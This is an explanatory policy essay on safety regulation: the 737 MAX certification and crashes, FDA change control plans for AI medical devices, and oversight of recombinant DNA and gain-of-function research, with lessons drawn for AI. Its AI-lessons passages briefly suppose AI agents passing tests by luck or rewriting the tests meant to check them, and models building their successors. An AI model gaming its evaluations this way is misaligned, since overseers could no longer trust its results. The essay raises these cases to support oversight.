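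A new version of an old aircraft needs only an amended type certificate. Under the changed product rule, the manufacturer must meet current standards where it has made significant changes, but can use older ones for parts it has not changed or where meeting the current ones would be impractical. This avoids retesting a wing that has flown safely for decades, but it also lets old features survive for a long time. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative.

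Most airliners with new type certificates since 1982 have had a central display that ranks faults by urgency for the pilots, but the 737 has none. Boeing argued that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA granted an exception. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, suggests that such a display might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

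### Inspectors on the company's payroll

The FAA authorises a unit inside Boeing to act on its behalf. The unit's members, called authorised representatives, are Boeing employees who decide whether particular systems meet the FAA's rules. The argument for this arrangement is that Boeing has specialists in every part of an aircraft and the FAA could never hire enough of its own. The arrangement is not obviously a bad one. Even DOT OIG, the office of the Department of Transportation's inspector general, began its critical 2021 audit by noting the FAA's excellent safety record.

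The same audit found that the arrangement did not make the representatives independent enough. In a 2016 Boeing survey, conducted at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about consequences if they reported it. FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing in at least one case, which involved lightning protection on the 787.

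### How MCAS grew

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing dealt with this through software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too steep, the wing stalls and stops producing enough lift. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

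MCAS used only one of the two sensors at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight, and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it. The pilots could stop it by using a pair of switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but only if they worked out what was happening. Boeing assumed they would, so it did not treat such a failure as potentially catastrophic.

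Boeing had evidence against this assumption from the start. In November 2012 one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no rule required them to.

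Boeing also had a financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made pilots of the older 737 train in a simulator before flying the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

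In March 2016, late in development, the MAX's two most senior managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling near a stall at low speed. The original could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and the new version by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's engineers did not redo their analysis of what would happen if MCAS failed. The chief project engineer, one of the two managers, later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had struggled with it.

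Within hours of that approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and FAA officials who did not know about the redesign agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. In June, after a test flight, an authorised representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings, and another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. This is close to what happened in both crashes.

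Boeing mentioned the change to the FAA in briefings but played it down, according to Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. The FAA's flight-test staff also knew about it. But American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing submitted no certification documents detailing the change, and that key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training did not know about it. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail until January 2019, after the first crash.

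Boeing and the FAA said that the certification had followed the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had used the established process. (Boeing did admit, in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.) The House committee took the apparent compliance as a reason to change the rules, which seems right, because an engineer could leave the most important failure unanalysed, and a representative could keep quiet about a frightening test result, without breaking any rules.

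### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had just fitted. The sensor's false readings caused MCAS to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had switched off the power.

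A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157.

The cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of MAX aircraft, because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017 and, with the consent of an authorised representative, planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash. By then it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The alert was not strictly a safety requirement, but it was part of the approved design.

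### Why the MAX kept flying

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that referred crews to existing procedures, according to a hearing memo from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019). FAA staff had mentioned MCAS in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines only on 10 November, after they asked about it.

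On 3 December FAA staff completed a quantitative risk analysis. They estimated that without a fix to MCAS, more than 15 further MAX aircraft would crash over the fleet's roughly 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA still let the MAX fly while Boeing rewrote the software.

The decision looks less reckless given the FAA's own assumptions. The agency expected to have the fix by July 2019. Its assumed rate of fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service even by March, so they would have flown only about 230 aircraft-years between December and July. On this rough calculation, the chance of another crash before the fix was only about 2%.

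But the FAA had also assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly to a false activation. Of the two crews that had already faced one in service, one crashed and the other needed help from an off-duty pilot. If the true failure rate were one in two, the risk would be 50 times higher, and the same calculation would predict more than one crash before July. Two cases are little evidence, and the November directive should have improved the odds. Even so, the estimate depended heavily on the one-in-a-hundred figure, for which the FAA had little evidence, and Boeing's simulator test suggested that the figure was far too optimistic.

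Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that the single sensor, the redesign and the broken alert had not seriously concerned him when he learned of them, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. Boeing took the same view. At a November 2018 meeting, one of its officials told American Airlines pilots that the function and a trained pilot were both "part of the system". The pilots objected that nobody had told them the function existed.

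The risk estimate may also never have reached the people who could act on it. It went to a review board in Seattle. A year later, Bahrami said he was unfamiliar with its details, and the FAA refused to tell the committee who else had known about it. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off".

In December, Boeing told the FAA that it had not analysed some sensor failures and had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign, but said that neither omission broke the rules. The FAA's review reached the same conclusion early in 2019. Officials had checked Boeing's compliance when they urgently needed to know whether the aircraft was safe. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft between the two crashes.

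Democratic staff wrote the House report with hindsight, so the inspector general's later review is a useful check on it. According to HSToday, that review found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its normal process for assessing risk. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* adds that the FAA's guidance was a decade old and that it lacked quantifiable data on how people respond. After the second crash, the FAA waited for more detailed flight data and grounded the MAX on 13 March; by then, China, the European Union and Canada had acted. The reviewers did not find that managers had overridden internal recommendations, and the FAA's process did not require anyone to stop the flights even when the agency forecast 15 crashes.

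### What Congress and the FAA changed

The MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists seven safety issues that contributed to the accidents, and describes tests of new software that uses both flight control computers at once. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots react when MCAS fails, a number central to the earlier risk estimate.

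In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but limited it. The FAA must now approve the people who act on its behalf inside a manufacturer, and managers who interfere with them face fines. The FAA cannot delegate findings of compliance for critical systems on large airliners until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour itself. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. Under this law, the right officials would probably have learned about MCAS.

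The changed product rule has been harder to fix. The inspector general's 2021 audit recommended updating it to deal with new technology in old designs, and DOT OIG still lists that recommendation as open. In October 2026 the FAA certified another derivative, the 737-10, after nearly 1,000 test flights. Boeing (2026) says the plane has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. But pilots may still lack information about other parts of the MAX. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that the inspector general urged the FAA to warn pilots about an engine device linked to smoke in the cockpit, which training simulators did not adequately reproduce.

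The FAA was more careful about returning Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates, which it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks. After eight months the FAA said that both had found comparable production quality, and in July 2026 it restored Boeing's full authority (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). This was a sensible way to compare delegates with inspectors, although Boeing's staff presumably knew which weeks were theirs, and the comparison covered checks of finished aircraft, which are easier than judging a new design.

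### A speed limit on the factory

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft. Later that month it approved an inspection procedure for returning them to service and told Boeing that it would not allow the company to expand MAX production, which capped output at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA froze the production rate without calculating how many aircraft Boeing could safely build.

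The cap is easy to enforce because finished aircraft are hard to hide and Boeing cannot deliver one without an airworthiness certificate. It is much harder to tell whether the factory has improved enough to build aircraft faster. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA described audits covering 16 parts of Boeing's quality system, including its control of suppliers and defects that get past its checks. The FAA also audits Boeing's delegated unit at least every two years.

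DOT OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged these checks "not effective". FAA policy required 18 audits a year for Boeing and all its suppliers, which the inspector general considered too few for such a large and complex manufacturer. The FAA did more than this minimum between 2021 and 2023. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2024), the FAA had also not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system worked.

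The FAA raised the production cap to 42 aircraft a month in 2025, and in May 2026 its head said the agency supported an increase to 47. Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reported in September that wing production was holding Boeing back. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported that in November Boeing was still completing an FAA audit, which it must finish before it can deliver 737s from its new assembly line in Everett and speed up production. The FAA has therefore kept some control over the pace of production by making the next increase depend on evidence from the factory.

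### What this means for AI

An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depends on Boeing, because much of the relevant expertise is inside a few companies. Embedded evaluators, such as those California may place in AI companies, could help if someone other than the developer employs them. But independence alone would not have been enough in the MAX's case, because the FAA's own flight-test staff knew about the redesign and that information still didn't reach the people deciding on pilot training. A developer should have to report alarming test results directly to whoever makes the safety decision, even if the results break no rule.

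Regulators also need to judge an upgrade by what it allows a system to do. Suppose a company lets an existing model start training runs or approve changes to its successor without asking a person. The model has not changed, so a rule based on training compute would not trigger a new review. Yet the system has gained authority, as MCAS did in 2016, and its failures could be much worse. Reviewers should compare each version with the last one they examined thoroughly, because small changes can add up. This could happen much faster in AI, where a company might produce twelve versions in a year or two, than it did with the 737, which took half a century to reach its twelfth derivative.

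Many safety arguments rely on human review of AI-written code, much as Boeing's relied on pilots. Companies can measure how well reviewers do by planting known faults in the code and counting how many they catch. A regulator could then set in advance the failure rate at which automated research must stop, and name the official who must order it to stop. Otherwise, staff could produce an alarming estimate and just file it, as they did in December 2018.

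A cap on AI research would be harder to police than one on aircraft production. California's proposed limit on computing power would require inspectors to count operations inside data centres and work out which served research. The FAA's practice of raising its cap in steps might be easier to apply to AI. A regulator could hold a developer at its current pace until an audit showed that its safeguards were working, then allow a modest increase and check again.

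## Medical software that changes after approval: the FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before companies can sell them, and US law counts diagnostic software as a device. A manufacturer must generally go back to the FDA before making a significant change to a device. For software that learns from data, this could mean a new application every time the company retrains it. Manufacturers can now instead ask the FDA to approve a list of future changes, and the tests those changes must pass, at the same time as the device.

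### Locked and adaptive software

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence. In both cases, the FDA traditionally evaluated a single version of the device.

At first, the FDA authorised only "locked" machine-learning software, with few if any exceptions. A company trains locked software before selling it, and the same input then always produces the same output. Adaptive software keeps changing as it processes new data. A company can also retrain locked software from time to time and release a new locked version. Under the old rules, it needed a new submission for each version that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

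Locking a model means that the regulator knows exactly what it approved, but the model's performance can still get worse. If a hospital buys new scanners or starts treating older patients, a model trained on the old images may make more mistakes. The manufacturer may have the data to fix this but put off retraining because it would have to apply again. In April 2019 the FDA proposed change control plans to address this problem.

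Congress explicitly authorized change control plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*) lets a manufacturer make a change without a new application if the change is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved. The device must be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot sell an inadequate device by promising to retrain it later.

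When a company applies to sell a new device by comparing it with an existing one, called the predicate, Congress lets it use only the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed under a plan. Otherwise, changes that no official had examined could become the baseline for the next device and then for the one after that, a problem familiar from the 737.

### What goes into a plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The agency reissued this guidance in August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025).

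The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the company can test. The company should also say how often it expects to update the device and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA will consider plans that let software update itself, but suggests that companies limit how much automatic updates can change the software.

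The modification protocol explains how the company will collect new data, retrain and test the model, install the update and tell users. It also states the results each new version must achieve. Developers should have no access to the test data while they work on the model. The company should compare the new version with the original device as well as with the latest version, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed. If the new version fails, the company must record the failure and drop the change. It may test again only if it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

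The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of making all of them.

An authorised plan is binding, even though the guidance is not. A manufacturer that departs from its plan will generally be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to stop. Detecting a departure is harder, because the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files, and the FDA does not intend to review completed changes again when the company next submits an application. The agency would therefore probably learn of a breach from an inspection, a complaint or an injury.

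### An X-ray tool retrained on new hospitals

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a tool that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves worrying images up the radiologist's queue. Suppose the tool catches 85% of misplaced tubes, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it on X-rays from new hospitals. (The FDA gives no figures, so the numbers here are invented.)

The manufacturer has to set the target before anyone sees the results. The target might require the retrained tool to score above 85% even at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, without raising more false alarms. If the tool catches 368 of 400 misplaced tubes in a new test set, it scores 92%, with an interval of about 89% to 94%, and passes. If it catches 46 of 50, it also scores 92%, but the interval runs from about 81% to 97%, so it fails, because it may have got worse. The plan therefore needs to specify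 the size of the test set. The test images should generally come from different hospitals than the training images, and the manufacturer should check results for separate groups of patients, because a better average can hide a decline in one group.

| Change to the tool | Does it need a new submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining on X-rays from new hospitals, following the protocol and meeting the targets | No |
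| Working with additional X-ray machines, if the plan lists this change and the tool passes the tests | No |
| The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding which tubes were misplaced | Yes, because the company did not follow the protocol |
| Detecting collapsed lungs as well, even with equal accuracy | Yes, because the plan did not list this change |
| Use on a group of patients outside the tool's intended use | Yes |

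The manufacturer would also generally need a new submission to change the plan itself. An unexpected improvement can require one too. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability before it starts. The company cannot advertise this ability under its existing plan, which contains no method for testing predictions.

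The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, but it does not require every plan to include one. For the feeding-tube tool, a reasonable trigger might be the number of misses that radiologists find in a monthly check. Suppose they check 1,000 X-rays each month, of which 20 show a misplaced tube. A tool that catches 92% would miss one or two a month on average, and a tool that had slipped to 80% would miss about four. But by chance, the 92% tool would also miss four or more in about one month in 14. Rolling back after four misses would therefore sometimes withdraw a good update, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave a bad update in use for months.

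Companies have used these plans on real devices. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the retraining of Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a form of lung scarring. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity (the share of sick patients it catches) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to check that the new version was no worse for particular groups of patients.

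### How many devices have plans

According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, though the agency warns that the list is incomplete. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the listed devices used generative AI.

Few AI devices have change control plans. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found plans for only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers called this a missed opportunity and said the barriers to using the plans had not yet been identified. They also found that 10% of the plans had no public list of the changes the company could make. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized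 by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. The shares probably differ partly because the researchers identified AI devices and plans in different ways.

### What monitoring after sale has found

Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The agency collects these reports in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports.

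The number of reports is a poor measure of how dangerous a device is, because nobody knows how often doctors and patients used each one, and a careful manufacturer may report more. One platform for monitoring heart rhythms had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people. The database contained two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device. Babic and colleagues also found that every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general.

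The main problem is that many AI failures are invisible in a single case, and better forms would not fix that. If a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may have worked perfectly. If it gives 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 are ill, the tool is overestimating the risk, but no individual doctor would have an event to report. The same is true when a model slowly loses accuracy because the patients have changed. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter on changes in their training data and in how hospitals use their devices.

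Recalls are a second source of evidence. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of those recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. This fits the idea that weak evidence before sale leads to more recalls, but the link was much less certain once the researchers adjusted for other differences between devices. Products combining hardware and software had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software, so many of these recalls may have had little to do with AI.

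Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE or in safety notices from 18 European countries. This is the most worrying figure for anyone relying on monitoring, because the public warning systems apparently gave no sign of trouble with these devices. However, the researchers matched devices by name and could have missed some reports.

Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covers devices cleared up to July 2023 and has similar totals. Of these devices, 5.2% had adverse-event reports and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates were lower than for other devices cleared through the 510(k) process, perhaps because AI devices are safer or because their failures are harder to notice.

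### Could monitoring replace review?

In October 2025 the FDA received a petition on behalf of Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, to exempt several types of radiology AI from premarket review under certain conditions. Manufacturers would have judged the risks themselves and written their own plans for monitoring devices after sale. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, and Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limitations of monitoring among the agency's reasons.

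The petition argued that radiologists would readily notice if a device got worse. The FDA replied that radiologists often cannot know at the time whether the software is right. In breast screening, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. RSNA, a radiologists' society, similarly said that failures in radiology AI may go unnoticed.

The FDA also had evidence that its reviews were finding problems. In one category of radiology software, it had at some point put on hold every device it cleared over several years, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results. Carey adds in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that many of these manufacturers had already won clearance for a similar product. This is a good argument against trusting a company because of its record, although it doesn't show how many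 of the deficiencies would have harmed patients. The FDA suggested that manufacturers use change control plans instead.

Four months later, in an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency considered a partial trade of the same kind. It asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before authorising generative AI devices in return for stronger monitoring, such as periodic retesting and reviews of sample outputs by doctors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a further difficulty. A device may run on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can update. The FDA asked how the device's manufacturer should detect and evaluate such changes.

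Under existing rules, a manufacturer retests a device when it changes the design. But Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that a generative AI device may change continuously, or its performance may drift, without a distinct modification that would prompt a retest. Lenz also says that the FDA has previously suggested accepting more uncertainty but has been reluctant to do so in practice. The FDA's page for its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

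### A change plan for AI research

Some of the FDA's rules could carry over to self-improving AI. A developer could commit to its tests before training a model, and regulators could require it to stop for a new review if the model turned out to have an important ability that the plan did not mention. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for changes that a developer foresees.

Frontier AI developers would find it much harder to write the list of changes. A feeding-tube tool has one job, so its manufacturer can say what retraining should improve and test the retrained tool on X-rays where experts know the answer. A frontier developer can't list a new model's abilities in advance, and nobody has a set of correct answers for how the model should behave while building its successor. A plan to "make the model better at research" would be far too vague for the FDA because it would cover almost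 any change.

Automated research also makes it easier to pass a test by luck. If a useless update has a 5% chance of passing and AI agents try 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the results are independent. The FDA already asks manufacturers how they will stop developers from learning too much about the test data by using it repeatedly. An AI company would also have to prevent its agents from accessing or rewriting its tests.

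A plan for AI research would also have to apply earlier, from the start of internal deployment. The FDA's plans control which versions reach the market, and a manufacturer can train any number of others in its laboratory, where they do not affect patients' care. Rollback would also be less effective. A hospital can reinstall last month's X-ray software, but if model A has already written training code for model B, withdrawing A does not undo its effect on B. The developer would need records of which models helped to build which others, and might have to withdraw several at once.

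A change plan might still work for narrow parts of AI research. For example, a developer could get advance permission to make its training code run faster if tests showed that the code still produced an equivalent model. The developer would need a new application before letting an AI system approve changes to its successor. Faster code would still carry a risk, because it could pass every test and yet leave people less time to review each generation of models.

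## Pathogen and gene research: pauses, containment and control through funding

An X-ray tool that fails its tests in the developer's laboratory harms nobody, but a virus that escapes from a laboratory can copy itself and spread, even if nobody meant to turn it into a product. The experiment itself is risky, so safeguards have to be in place before it starts. Biologists have argued about those safeguards since the early 1970s. The US government has imposed most of them as conditions on research grants and few as law.

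### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a fairly easy way to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Many laboratories could soon make this recombinant DNA.

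In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in Science asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but every laboratory appears to have complied. The field was small, several of its leaders had signed, and most of its money came from public grants.

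About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that were stricter for experiments with a higher estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous work. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines. These prohibited six kinds of experiment, including cloning genes for potent toxins and deliberately releasing recombinant organisms. An institution that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding.

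### Sealed rooms and disabled bacteria

The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, which resemble the biosafety levels that laboratories use today.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good ordinary practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Limited access, and care to avoid creating airborne droplets |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards, and ventilated safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, showers and treatment of all waste |

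Rooms leak and people make mistakes, so the guidelines added biological containment, which means disabling the host organism so that it dies outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a biologist based in Britain, had promoted the idea at Asilomar. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred a strain of E. coli that could not build its cell wall without a chemical that is scarce in the human gut. Bile also killed the strain. The work took him much longer than people at Asilomar had expected, because early versions kept surviving.

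For a host at the second of three levels of biological containment, no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under test conditions that mimicked escape. A dense culture has about a billion cells per millilitre, so a 10-millilitre spill would contain 10 billion cells and leave up to about 100 survivors. A spill of 10 litres, the largest culture the guidelines generally allowed, could leave 100,000. The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. For most experiments with primate DNA, a laboratory could use either a P4 room with a second-level host or a P3 room with a host that had also passed tests in animals.

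Enforcement relied heavily on researchers' honesty. In early 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified one, but the public didn't learn of the incident until Science reported it months later.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Containment let scientists test their fears by experiment. In a P4 laboratory, NIH researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into E. coli, then fed the bacteria to mice or injected them. The bacteria either failed to infect the mice or did so far less effectively than the virus. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of E. coli could not easily become an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria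 cannot edit out, so a random piece of animal DNA was less likely to have any effect in a bacterium.

NIH began loosening the guidelines at the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most routine experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice. It could do this quickly because the rules were conditions on its own funding. In 1977 Congress had considered several bills that would have made similar rules law and extended them to private companies, but it passed none.

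Supporters of Asilomar see it as a rare case in which scientists recognised a possible danger early and stopped before anyone got hurt. Berg later argued that it had also won the public's trust. James Watson, who signed the 1974 letter, came to think it had been a mistake, because it frightened people about risks that turned out to be tiny and burdened laboratories for years. Other critics pointed out that the participants were mostly setting rules for their own work, and that the organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda.

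Watson's complaint is stronger against the guidelines than against the pause. Nobody could have known in 1974 that the risks were small, and putting off two kinds of experiment for seven months did little harm. The guidelines were a greater burden because they required several years of expensive containment for work that proved harmless. The scientists' self-interest probably narrowed the agenda, but it did not make the rules lax, since they were stricter than necessary. The good outcome is also weak evidence that the guidelines would have stopped a dangerous organism, because they probably never had to.

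### Making pathogens worse on purpose

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Most of it is harmless, but some makes a pathogen deadlier or more contagious, often to learn which natural mutations to watch for. In 2011, teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin announced that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell describes the voluntary halt that followed, which lasted until January 2013.

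The government's own pause began in October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue.

In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause, and its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), introduced a review framework. Agencies had to refer a project to an HHS panel if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. By 2021 the panel had examined only three projects, perhaps because there was little such research or because agencies did not refer it. In 2023 GAO auditors asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated". *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes the auditors'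 view that, without a clear standard, HHS could not be sure it was seeing every project it should. Outsiders also knew little about who sat on the panel. The auditors could not tell whether it had the necessary expertise, according to *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* (The Hill).

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a policy that would have sent more experiments to special review. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus for clarity but told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that the government would still tell the public too little about the research it evaluated. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, one day before its start date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, after institutions had prepared to comply (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions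 Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025).

### From suspension to prohibition

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines dangerous research as work that could have significant consequences for society and that might "seek or achieve" at least one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, more transmissible, able to infect new hosts or resistant to useful drugs. The order required agencies to end funding for such work in China and other countries without adequate oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write that policy but took more than 14 months.

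NIH meanwhile had to decide which projects to suspend. It gave grantees 13 days to report their own, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. In July 2025 it suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that involved tuberculosis, and an NIH letter flagged 172 more awards for possible suspension. The microbiologists' society ASM complained that the stop-work orders covered experiments that had been standard and safe for more than 40 years. The wording helps explain this, since the list includes resistance, and tuberculosis researchers often make bacteria resistant to a drug to find out how the drug works.

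NIH's infectious-disease staff had identified projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they thought did not. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and ordered a pause for the full list, according to the agency's statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. It was reasonable to include doubtful cases in a temporary pause while officials sorted out the rules. But the pause lasted much longer than planned, and doubtful cases can include useful research, such as tuberculosis studies.

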